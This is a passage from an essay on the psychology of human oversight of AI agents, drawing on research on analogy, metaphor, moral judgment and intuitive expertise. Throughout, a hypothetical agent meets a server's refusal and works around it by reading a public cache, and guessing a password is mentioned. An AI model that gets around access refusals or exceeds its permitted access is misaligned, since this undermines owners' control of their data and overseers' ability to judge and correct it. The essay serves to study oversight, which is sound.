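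Before any hint, 69% of those who read the original version solved the radiation problem. Replacing the lasers with ultrasound reduced this to 38%, changing the constraint reduced it to 33%, and doing both reduced it to 13%. Surface and structure therefore mattered about equally. After a hint, the surface hardly mattered. Overall, 68% of those who had read about lasers solved the problem, compared with 64% of those who had read about ultrasound. Structure still mattered, as 78% of those who had read about fragile glass solved it, compared with 54% of those who had read about weak machines. With only 15 or 16 people in each group, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the change after the hint is what we would expect if surface features mainly help people find a source and structural ones help them use it.

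An overseer rarely gets a hint of this kind, because anyone who could name the right precedent would already understand the case. A vaguer reminder to look for similar cases may not help either. In an experiment by Trench, Rivas and colleagues (*Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*), telling people to search for analogous situations while they solved a problem made them no more likely to find one than leaving them to think of one spontaneously.

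### What comes to mind and what seems sound

Gentner and colleagues set out to measure retrieval and judgment separately. In their first experiment, 30 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla offers him some of hers, and he is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any of the old ones they were reminded of.

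One new story kept the structure but changed the characters. A small country called Zerdia makes the world's smartest computers. Its neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles, Zerdia offers to sell it some computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. Another story had similar characters but a different structure. An eagle gives a sportsman some of her feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, then is killed by a bolt fitted with them. A third version had similar events, but its characters and structure were different.

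The students then rated how sound each match was, meaning how well someone could predict one story from the other. A second experiment used new participants, a separate group of raters, and a fourth kind of story that resembled the original in every way. It produced these results:

| What the new story shared with the old one | Old stories recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Events, characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
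| Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| Events and characters | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters raised recall from about one story in ten to more than half, but made almost no difference to soundness. A shared plot raised soundness but made little difference to recall. Across all pairs of stories, the correlation between recall and soundness was 0.008. In a third experiment, stories that shared characters and almost nothing else led people to recall 17% of the originals, compared with 7% for true analogies.

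In a fourth experiment, people could tell possible matches apart by structure when they had to choose between them, so they had taken in the plots.

The soundness ratings are somewhat encouraging for oversight, because people don't simply trust whatever comes to mind. In the first experiment, students who had recalled a story because of its characters then rated that kind of match as poor. An overseer who is given a bad analogy and enough time can probably see that it is bad. But rejecting a bad analogy, such as the burglar, doesn't bring a better one, such as the librarian, to mind. The ratings also measure only what people regard as sound. The stories came with their endings, so the raters never had to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, whereas an analyst reads an agent's log before the ending is known.

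### Why memory searches by surface

Forbus and colleagues built a computer model, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), to explain why people retrieve cases that they would themselves reject. Comparing the structure of two situations takes a lot of computation, and a person remembers far too many situations to compare a new one with each. The model therefore starts with a filter that takes little computation (MAC), then compares structure (FAC) only for the few memories that pass.

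For the filter, the model reduces each situation to a content vector, a list of numbers that records how much of each kind of element it contains. To compare two situations, it multiplies the numbers for each element and adds up the results, which mathematicians call taking the dot product:

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Here a₁ is the amount of the first element in the new situation, b₁ is the amount in the remembered one, and so on. The score is high when the two situations contain the same things. It doesn't depend on how those things are related, so "the server refused the agent" and "the agent refused the server" have the same vector.

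A toy version for the cache episode might count only how many of four things a situation includes: a server, a file, a denial of access and a public copy. The log contains all four. If the analyst remembers a data breach in which someone was denied access to a server, guessed a password and downloaded files, that memory scores 3. The librarian's errand has a public copy but no server, computer file or error message, so it scores 1. A morning when a faulty update made the server deny everyone access to their files also scores 3, though nobody did anything. If only the two highest-scoring memories get through, the analyst compares the agent with a thief and a software fault, and not with the librarian.

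The second stage uses the structure-mapping engine, a program that applies the rules of Gentner's theory. It pairs the parts of each memory that passed the first stage with parts of the new situation, estimates how sound the match is, and lists the inferences that would follow. It would rate the breach as a partial match and the faulty update as a poor one. It would have rated the librarian as a good match, but the first stage had filtered that memory out.

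Forbus and colleagues wanted a model that would mostly retrieve cases similar in both surface and structure, often retrieve cases similar only on the surface, and occasionally retrieve a case similar only in structure. People do make this last kind of connection, as when the periodic table reminded someone of musical octaves, but they do so rarely, and nothing in the model makes it more likely when a decision is important.

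### Were the memory tests unfair?

Perhaps people did badly with Karla the hawk because they didn't care about the story. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar raised this kind of objection in 2000. When they asked people to produce analogies to support an argument, most of the analogies shared a structure with the topic but had little surface similarity to it. Politicians and scientists also seem to draw distant comparisons easily. On this view, laboratory experiments underestimated people's ability because they involved memorising dozens of trivial stories.

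One reply is that people in such a task may not be remembering anything, since someone who wants to argue against a public subsidy can invent a suitable comparison on the spot. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino addressed this in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (2014) by using sources they knew people remembered, including popular films such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read about a situation analogous to an episode in a film and came up with a persuasive analogy for it. The film was used by 70% of participants when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. Surface similarity also had a strong effect when the sources were people's memories of their own lives, which are not trivial material.

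A different criticism concerns the stories themselves. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, pointed out in effect that the eagle and hawk stories share much of their plot as well as their surface details. In both, someone tries to avert an attack by giving the attacker what he wants, and the plots differ only at the end. They wrote surface matches that had no plot in common with the target story. In one target story, a pizza seller responds to a new competitor by giving him advice on his dough, and the grateful competitor moves his truck elsewhere. The surface match was about two pizza sellers who change costume and sell German sausages. The structural match was about two girls competing for a boy. People recalled around 80% of the structural matches, nearly four times the rate for surface matches.

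This is the opposite of what Gentner and colleagues had found. Minervino and Trench (2022), in *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, think this result occurred because participants had only six to eight stories to remember and could go through them one at a time until one fitted, which nobody can do with a lifetime of memories. They therefore returned to films, but this time the film that resembled their story on the surface did not share its structure. In their story, geologists recreate the quakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert. An engineer doubts that the project is safe, and she cancels it when the vibrations escape the barrier during her inspection. The story shares its plot with *Jurassic Park*, but its earthquake, geologist and rescue firefighter flying a helicopter match the disaster film *San Andreas*.

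Among the 50 people who knew both films, the story reminded 52% of *San Andreas* and 14% of *Jurassic Park*. A second experiment used news events from Argentina. A story about beavers in the gardens of a gated community reminded 38.5% of participants of the capybaras that had overrun a wealthy suburb of Buenos Aires. In the story, the beavers' official protectors turned out to be hunting them. This matches a scandal over a birthday party that the president's partner held during the pandemic, in breach of the president's own rules, but only 5.8% of participants thought of the party. In a later journal article, *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* (2024), Minervino and Trench again concluded that surface similarity dominates.

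Each of the two experiments from 2022 used a single story, and an earthquake is an unusually strong reminder of an earthquake film, so the percentages could be quite different with other material. Still, the advantage of surface similarity has now appeared with invented stories, films, news and personal memories, and in the main exception participants had a short list of candidates. An overseer reading a log usually has no such list, like the people who thought of *San Andreas*. She would be closer to Raynal's participants if she had half a dozen past incidents in front of her.

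### Experts, and why appearances usually help

Experts are better at recalling cases that resemble a new one only in structure, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, perhaps because they have learned their field's important patterns and the technical terms for them. Gentner and colleagues describe a more modest advantage in Laura Novick's study of mathematics problems, in which experts and novices both often began with a problem that only looked similar, but experts were quicker to discard it. *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, by Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports that people without such expertise can also improve their recall by comparing two examples with the same structure.

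It isn't obvious who the expert is when an agent does something new. The company's security engineer has seen hundreds of intrusions and will recognise one even in a log with no obvious sign of a break-in. A research librarian would recognise a search for an alternative copy just as quickly. Each knows the structures common in their own field, and each may find a familiar one in the cache episode, because it fits both. Expertise makes certain structures easier to recall, so it helps only if the new behaviour follows one of them.

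Searching memory by surface similarity works well for most purposes, because things that look alike tend to work alike. Minervino and Trench point out that if two situations both involve viruses, vaccines, hospitals and doctors, they are probably both pandemics. Memories found this way will usually have the right structure, and their details will be relevant too. A person facing one pandemic learns more from another pandemic than from a war. People may be bad at recalling distant analogies because those are seldom the most useful ones.

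This defence depends on a correlation between surface and structure that people have learned from animals, tools and other people. The correlation is probably weaker for AI systems. Language models write like people because developers trained them on human writing. When a colleague apologises for ignoring an instruction, the apology is usually some evidence that he remembers the instruction and will try to follow it. An agent can produce the same apology, but if it keeps no record from one session to the next, the apology is no evidence of what it will do tomorrow.

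The mistaken expectations about ChatGPT in section 2 fit this pattern. On the surface, a chatbot resembles a person answering questions, so people wrongly expected difficulty to affect its errors the way it affects a person's.

Surface cues can also mislead people about which AI systems are alike. Two products with different names, colours and tones may run on the same model and share its faults. A company may also replace the model behind a product without changing how the product looks, and users will keep relying on their experience of the old one. Agents' logs consist largely of computer security terms, such as permissions, tokens and denials, whatever the agent is doing. An overseer who uses those terms to recall similar cases will therefore tend to think of break-ins.

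A model trained on human writing may have learned some of the patterns behind the words, in which case an analogy with a person could still predict its behaviour quite well. But the resemblance looks equally strong whether or not the model has learned those patterns. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably surface similarity indicates structural similarity across the behaviour of AI systems. An overseer would need to know this before trusting the first analogy that came to mind.

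### Inferences that turn into memories

Suppose the analyst settles on the burglar analogy, writes nothing down and returns to the incident a week later. She may remember that the owner of the figures had wanted to keep them from the agent, although nothing in the log showed this.

Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, tested whether this happens. Students read about a political question, such as whether to legalise marijuana. For half of them, the text ended with a paragraph about the prohibition of alcohol, which had led criminal organisations to take over production and distribution. The text compared the two situations in one sentence and left readers to work out the details. A week later, 44 students wrote down everything they remembered about the text. Blanchette and Dunbar looked for statements about marijuana that followed from the comparison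 but were not in the text, such as the claim that criminal organisations control its supply because it is illegal.

Among students who had read a detailed text of about three pages, 75% of those who saw the analogy included at least one such statement, compared with 25% of those who didn't. The 25% is the share who would write such a statement from general knowledge alone. Only 17% of those who saw the analogy in the long text mentioned it, and most had remembered a conclusion but forgotten where it came from.

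When the text was a single paragraph, however, 64% remembered the analogy, and the analogy did not reliably change how many included an inference. Each group had only about a dozen students, so this experiment is weak evidence for a difference between long and short texts. If the difference is real, it is a concern for anyone who reads long logs.

Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational Change and Analogy*, followed this up with four recognition-test experiments. Participants read a description of the target, then one of a possible source, and later picked out the sentences they had read before from a set. They wrongly recognised inferences from the analogy as part of the original description. This happened after different delays, with an unfamiliar subject, and when the source and target shared few surface features. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while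 still reading about the source, so the error probably began well before the memory test.

People can use an analogy without knowing it. Day and Gentner (2007) found that participants used an earlier example to interpret a later one with the same relations among its parts, but said they were unaware of doing so. The effect depended on how the parts of the two examples corresponded, so a vague sense of familiarity would not explain it.

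The evaluation step is supposed to catch inferences that don't fit the facts, but it can't catch an inference that people have mistaken for one of those facts. An analyst who wrongly remembers reading that the owner had withheld the figures will treat that memory as evidence for "intrusion", and if a colleague suggests the librarian, she will say it doesn't fit. She could check the log, but people look things up when they are unsure, and these participants believed they had read the inferences.

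The colleague may cause the same problem if he speaks first. If the first line of an incident report says "it's like a burglar trying the windows", everyone who reads on will have that analogy to reason from, and some of them may later remember details from it as part of the incident. If two reviewers agree because they both read that line, neither has checked the other's judgment.

### Metaphors for AI

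Before overseers meet an AI system, they have already heard people call AI an assistant, a tool, a brain or a parrot. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of such comparisons and their consequences for policy, collects 55 of them. It sorts them into comparisons about what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an agent, autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (an adviser, a weapon), and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a usurper of human decisions).

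The choice of analogy can settle a question before anyone has argued about it. A regulator who thinks of an AI system as a product will turn to product safety law, which may do little about risks that arise during development. In lawsuits over image generators, artists have described the systems as sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of their pictures. Their opponents compare the systems to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. If the collage comparison is right, the system contains copies of protected work, and its makers have a much weaker case that training it was lawful than they would if the inspector comparison were right.

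According to the review, a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be enough for a slogan, but an overseer should treat an analogy as wrong if it produces false predictions about the system she is watching. "Collage tool", for example, implies that stored pictures exist inside the model, and engineers can look for them. "Burglar" implies that the agent will conceal its route.

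The popular metaphors for AI also change. Making Science Public (2025), a blog on science and language, reports that a list of AI metaphors from August 2024 mostly conveyed wonder and usefulness, such as the oracle and the crystal ball, and that the selection had shifted a year later. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured such a change in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", and collected 11,790 usable answers. These fell into 20 main groups, including the tool, the brain, the thief, the god and the synthesizer, which combines ideas as a chef combines ingredients.

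Cheng and colleagues used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Over the period, scores for human likeness rose by 34% and scores for warmth by 41%. The scores and the type of metaphor together accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less.

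These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. Someone who has had good experiences with a chatbot will trust it and may also call it a friend. The question was also about AI in general, at a time when few people had watched an agent work. A person who thinks of AI as a library might still think of an agent as a burglar when it works around a refusal. To find out whether a metaphor changes people's judgment, researchers have to assign the metaphors.

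In the most famous experiment of this type, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report on crime in a fictional city. The report described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it. Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend law enforcement, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to treating the causes. Cheng and colleagues say that people who saw crime as a virus preferred rehabilitation to punishment. The Institute for Law & AI gives a more cautious account, in which most people recommended law and order under either metaphor, but the majority was smaller for the virus.

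Even that smaller effect is in dispute. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in four experiments in 2014, adding a version with neither metaphor and, in some experiments, measuring people's views before they read anything. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but that the metaphor had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and they found an effect again with updated materials. A single word probably can move some people's policy views a little, but an effect that depends on the wording and on public opinion at the time is weak evidence for claims about how metaphors shape AI policy.

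Effects on how people treat a particular AI system may be larger, because users have fewer settled opinions about it than about crime. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants relied on an AI more indiscriminately when it had a name and a humanlike manner. A name and a manner are more than a metaphor, though, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words. A warmer or grander image also doesn't always help a product. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues in which people preferred AI agents that seemed less competent. Users who expect an expert notice each failure, but the same performance may pleasantly surprise someone expecting a beginner.

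## Are judgments of good and bad learned as reliably as categories of objects?

An analyst who compares the agent at the cache to a burglar is judging its action as well as describing it, because burglary is wrong by definition. Evidence such as the sales report's list of sources can correct the description, but it is less clear what could correct the judgment.

This problem hardly arises with a new animal. People had reasonable grounds for counting whales as fish, but anatomists could show them that whales have lungs and nurse their young. Whales had these features whatever anyone called them. The cache episode also has hidden facts, such as why the server refused. But the analyst might learn all of them and still be unsure whether the agent did wrong, and there may be no further facts that would settle the question.

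### Cases that no definition foresaw

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say about a creature that looks and purrs like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and our concept of a cat doesn't settle which. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* mentions other examples of Waismann's, including a disappearing friend and radioactive gold. Waismann argued that nobody can foresee every circumstance that might bear on the use of such a word, so any definition leaves some cases open. He called this the porosity of concepts, and English-speaking philosophers call it open texture. *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument* (2023) describes a term as open-textured if there are possible cases, perhaps remote ones, with "no right answer" about whether it applies.

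Words for objects, such as "cat" and "gold", have open texture too, so it isn't peculiar to moral words. But if the giant cat turned up, biologists could study its genes and ancestry, and they would have good reason to choose whichever classification predicted most about it. To classify a new kind of act, people also have to decide what they want to protect, and they can't settle that with better predictions.

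The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about rules in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished the core of a rule, where its words settle the matter, from its penumbra, where a judge has to choose. If the analyst's company had a rule against getting into restricted files, guessing a password would be in the core and reading a public cache would be in the penumbra.

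Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the core depends on what a rule is for. As Schauer recounts, Fuller asked whether Hart's rule would stop patriots from mounting a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it threatens nobody's peace or safety. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule seems aimed at the second man, even though only the first has slept.

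Ronald Dworkin later defended a stronger view, that legal principles usually determine the right answer to a hard case before any judge considers it. His best-known example was an 1889 New York case in which a young man poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the law already contained this answer and the judges found it, while someone closer to Hart would say the law left the question open and the judges chose well.

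In the cache case, one principle is that people should respect what an owner meant to withhold. Another is that anyone may read what is already public. Both existed before the agent did anything, and they conflict. The philosophers' dispute therefore comes down to whether anything fixes the relative weight of these principles before somebody decides it. The answer affects what the four tests of a sound concept can show:

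| Test | If people decide the verdict | If principles already fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable over time | Matters once someone has decided; before that, a change of mind need not be a mistake | If the facts are the same, two conflicting verdicts can't both be right |
| Shared by competent judges | Agreement helps to establish the verdict | Agreement is evidence for the verdict, but everyone may be wrong |
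| Predicts consequences | Tests the description only | Tests the description only |
| Survives fuller information | Fully informed judges may still disagree | Judges who know enough and reason well should converge |

The analyst can't easily tell whether a question has no answer or she hasn't found it yet. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating these possibilities. She can at least look for the missing facts first. If her colleagues then agree on the facts but still disagree about the verdict, rereading the log won't help, and someone has to choose a verdict. Her quick judgment would then amount to making company policy, which may not be her job.

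### One feeling behind two judgments

An overseer needs to judge risk and benefit separately, but when people rate something high in benefit, they tend to rate it low in risk. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that both judgments come from one overall feeling about the thing. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a good or bad feeling.

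If that is right, people should rely on the feeling more when they have little time to think. In the first study, 54 psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, including cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, while the others could take as long as they liked. Across participants, the correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it. Correlations within each person's ratings differed less between the groups, averaging −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

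For the second study, students at the University of Oregon read short texts that discussed only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't mentioned any benefits. Individual students often didn't follow this pattern. When a text changed the rating it was about in the intended direction, the other rating moved as the theory predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved against the prediction in 23%.

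*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that reproduced the negative relationship. The role of feeling is less certain, because Finucane and colleagues inferred it from the ratings instead of measuring it. A student might instead reason that a safe industry is probably also well run and supplies a lot of electricity. Whatever the cause, people let their judgment of one attribute affect their judgment of the other, and they seem to do this more when rushed. Five seconds is a realistic time limit for someone who has to approve an agent's action every ten seconds. An analyst pleased with a useful sales report may therefore see less risk in how the agent got the figures, although the report's quality is no evidence of what the figures' owner wanted.

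### Verdicts without reasons

In a 2000 study, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students said this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the danger of birth defects, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, and Haidt took it as evidence that moral judgments usually come from fast intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

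Critics doubt that the students lacked reasons. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe the act would be as harmless as the story claimed. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued that the act was a bad risk even if it turned out well. By the same reasoning, someone could object to an agent that uses a stray password and does no damage, since neither the agent nor anyone watching could have been sure it would be harmless.

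People may also have good grounds for a judgment they can't explain. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before its blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they knew. When researchers asked them about particular babies, they identified a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

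An analyst who feels sure that the agent has intruded but can't say why may have noticed something real, or she may equally be reacting to a log full of words like "denied". Researchers could compare the nurses' judgments with blood tests, but no later test could confirm that Julie and Mark did wrong.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Professional ethicists ought to be among the best judges of moral cases, so their judgments should be among the most stable. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read a pair of moral scenarios affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

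Every participant read a scenario called Switch, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. They also read either Push, in which someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

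On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 (mildly good) when they read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. The share who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. The effect of order was no smaller among philosophers who knew the problem well, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two scenarios they saw the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

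The researchers made half the participants wait before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much as the others. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies confirmed the finding about philosophers.

Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to this kind of wording than college students.

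A judgment that changes with the order of the cases may not always be a mistake. Someone who has just condemned the shove may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills a person, and so revise her view of Switch. But people who read Switch first had also seen both scenarios by the end, and they more often judged them differently. Likewise, an analyst who reads about a stolen password before the cache log could reach a harsher verdict than a colleague who reads them in the opposite order. Ethical standards can also shift over a long series of judgments, but here a single earlier case was enough to change people's judgments.

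Order had little effect on some judgments. The average rating of Push only went from 5.5 to 5.2, and participants still thought it worse than Drop, and Drop worse than Switch. Judgments about general principles may be steadier too. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harming someone as a means from harming them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one order of scenarios and 46% after the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, so order made no clear difference. None of these experiments compared moral judgments with judgments about objects, which may also depend on order, but they do show that training and reflection are not enough to make moral judgments stable.

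### The first test-tube baby

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a useful case because people judged it before it had produced a child. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* mentions a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which counted IVF as genetic engineering, the field's loudest critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers.

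One of them, Leon Kass, objected that nobody could ethically choose unknown hazards for a child while also choosing to create that child. An editorial from the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on placing such embryos in the womb. The theologian Paul Ramsey later argued in written testimony to the government's Ethics Advisory Board that the country should not allow the procedure, "not now, not ever" (Americans United for Life, *On In Vitro Fertilization*, 2021).

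Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born healthy in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60% favoured the procedure, 28% opposed it and 53% would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child. By May 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong.

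Public opinion may have changed less than it seems. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* argues that people have rewritten the history, because the public's first reaction to the birth was approval. It's also unclear how many people changed their minds when the baby was born, because the 1969 and 1978 polls asked different questions. The 1969 question concerned God's will, while Gallup's 1978 question gave people a reason on each side, that IVF was "not natural" or that it would let infertile couples have children.

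People who approved of IVF in August 1978 were also generalising from one example. If IVF caused a serious defect in one in ten babies, the first baby would still have had a 90% chance of being born without one. Many people seem to have understood this. The report by the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare describes a Harris survey of 1,501 women from the same month. While 85% said that IVF should be an option for couples who couldn't otherwise have children, 63% wanted to ban it as standard practice until research showed whether it increased the risk of birth defects. Only 24% wanted it available immediately.

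Doctors could find out whether IVF caused birth defects, and millions of births have since provided evidence. Kass's concern about unknown hazards was reasonable in 1971, but it lost force as the hazards became known. The moral status of embryos, one of the main questions that troubled IVF's first critics, remains disputed. The Board explained that by "acceptable from an ethical standpoint" it meant that research was defensible but still open to legitimate dispute, rather than clearly right. In 2024, after more than four decades of experience with IVF, 49% of Americans thought it moral to destroy frozen embryos left over from the procedure and 43% disagreed.

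Growing approval of IVF does not prove that people learned anything, since they may have just become used to it. But treating their first judgment as final would have ruled out the births that provided the evidence on safety. Similarly, an overseer who bans every use of a cache would never see whether the practice causes harm.

### When quick intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but mostly found that they didn't. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled intuition requires two things:

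1. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues people can observe are reliably related to what happens next.
2. People need the opportunity to learn those regularities, through prolonged practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Commanders of firefighting companies largely meet both conditions. Fire spreads through buildings in ways that a person can learn to anticipate, and a commander soon finds out whether he was right. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders, drawing on more than ten years of experience with fires, usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and adopted it if they saw no problem. A situation can be regular even when chance plays a part. In poker, for example, good play improves the odds, although a good player can still lose a hand. Long-term political forecasters and people who try to predict the future value of individual stocks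 don't have such regularity to learn from.

Confidence is a poor guide to which situation someone is in. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that these predictions were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. An analyst's certainty about the cache may be no better founded.

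Her work may partly meet the first condition. An agent running on one model, with the same tools and similar tasks, may behave quite regularly. If agents that get around one refusal usually get around the next, she could learn to recognise the early signs. But an unannounced update to the model could end that regularity.

Even if the agent is perfectly regular, she does not meet the second condition when it does something new, because nobody can have had prolonged practice with unprecedented behaviour. At best, she has practised with something similar, which helps only if the similarity is structural.

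The overseer also gets little feedback afterwards. If she lets the agent use the cache and hears nothing more, the figures may have been harmless, or a competitor may have obtained them without anyone noticing. If she stops the agent, she never finds out what would have happened. The nurses' patients had blood tests whether or not a nurse was worried, but an overseer often gets no information about the cases she blocks.

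Feedback on the evaluative part of her judgment is even harder to get. The owner of the figures can correct a mistake of fact by telling her whether he meant to withhold them. But if two principles conflict and nobody has settled their relative weight, she can't learn the right verdict from any outcome. Her manager could tell her after each case whether he agreed, and with enough practice she would learn to predict his verdicts well. That would be useful if his job was to decide the policy, but it wouldn't show that his policy was good.

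Some oversight meets both conditions. An engineer who approves an agent's changes to a test database can see within seconds whether each change broke something. After several hundred changes, her quick sense that a command looks wrong deserves some trust, as long as the agent and the database stay much the same.

### What quick moral judgment does well

These doubts mostly concern cases in Hart's penumbra, but many cases are in the core. In 2007 Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban reported that people ranked 24 short descriptions of crimes in almost the same order when judging how much punishment each deserved. These crimes involved familiar wrongs such as violence, theft and fraud, and people agreed much less about other offences, such as those involving drugs. If an agent empties a customer's bank account or threatens an employee, an overseer can tell that something is wrong without a theory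 of agents, and she can expect nearly everyone to agree.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why such judgments might be trustworthy. People have practised recognising harm to others since early childhood, and those they hurt usually tell them at once. Someone who has experienced breaches of trust at work could also feel uneasy about the cache before she can explain why, much as the nurses did about a baby.

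This is a good argument for relying on quick judgment when the harm is visible. Robinson and Kurzban's descriptions specified who had done what to whom, but an agent's log may list only commands and file names. People who would all condemn the theft of a customer's data may not recognise the theft in a log line that records a transfer between two servers.

Quick judgment is also more useful for noticing a possible problem than for deciding whether it is one. A suspicion that the server's refusal mattered is enough reason for the analyst to pause the sales agent and ask the owner why the server refused. If she is wrong, the report is late. She needs much better grounds than a feeling about one log to write a rule for every agent in the company.

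## Why do people's standards shift while they are judging?

Suppose the analyst keeps pausing agents whose logs worry her, and the company's engineers fix the faults she finds. After a year, the agents no longer guess passwords or copy customers' data, and almost every log she reads is harmless. She still has to decide whether the remaining oddities count as intrusions. Her criterion, the point at which she starts to say "yes, this counts", should not have changed. But psychologists have found that criteria tend to move when clear cases become rare, and can move in either direction. In some experiments people start saying yes to milder cases, and in others they start missing obvious ones.

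### Blue dots and unethical experiments

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots and asked whether each one was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and each appeared for half a second. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of this range. That share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and remained there.

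By the end, the second group was calling some intermediate dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. The first group's answers barely changed, so boredom or practice can't explain the difference. Levari and colleagues called this widening of a category when its clear members become rare "prevalence-induced concept change".

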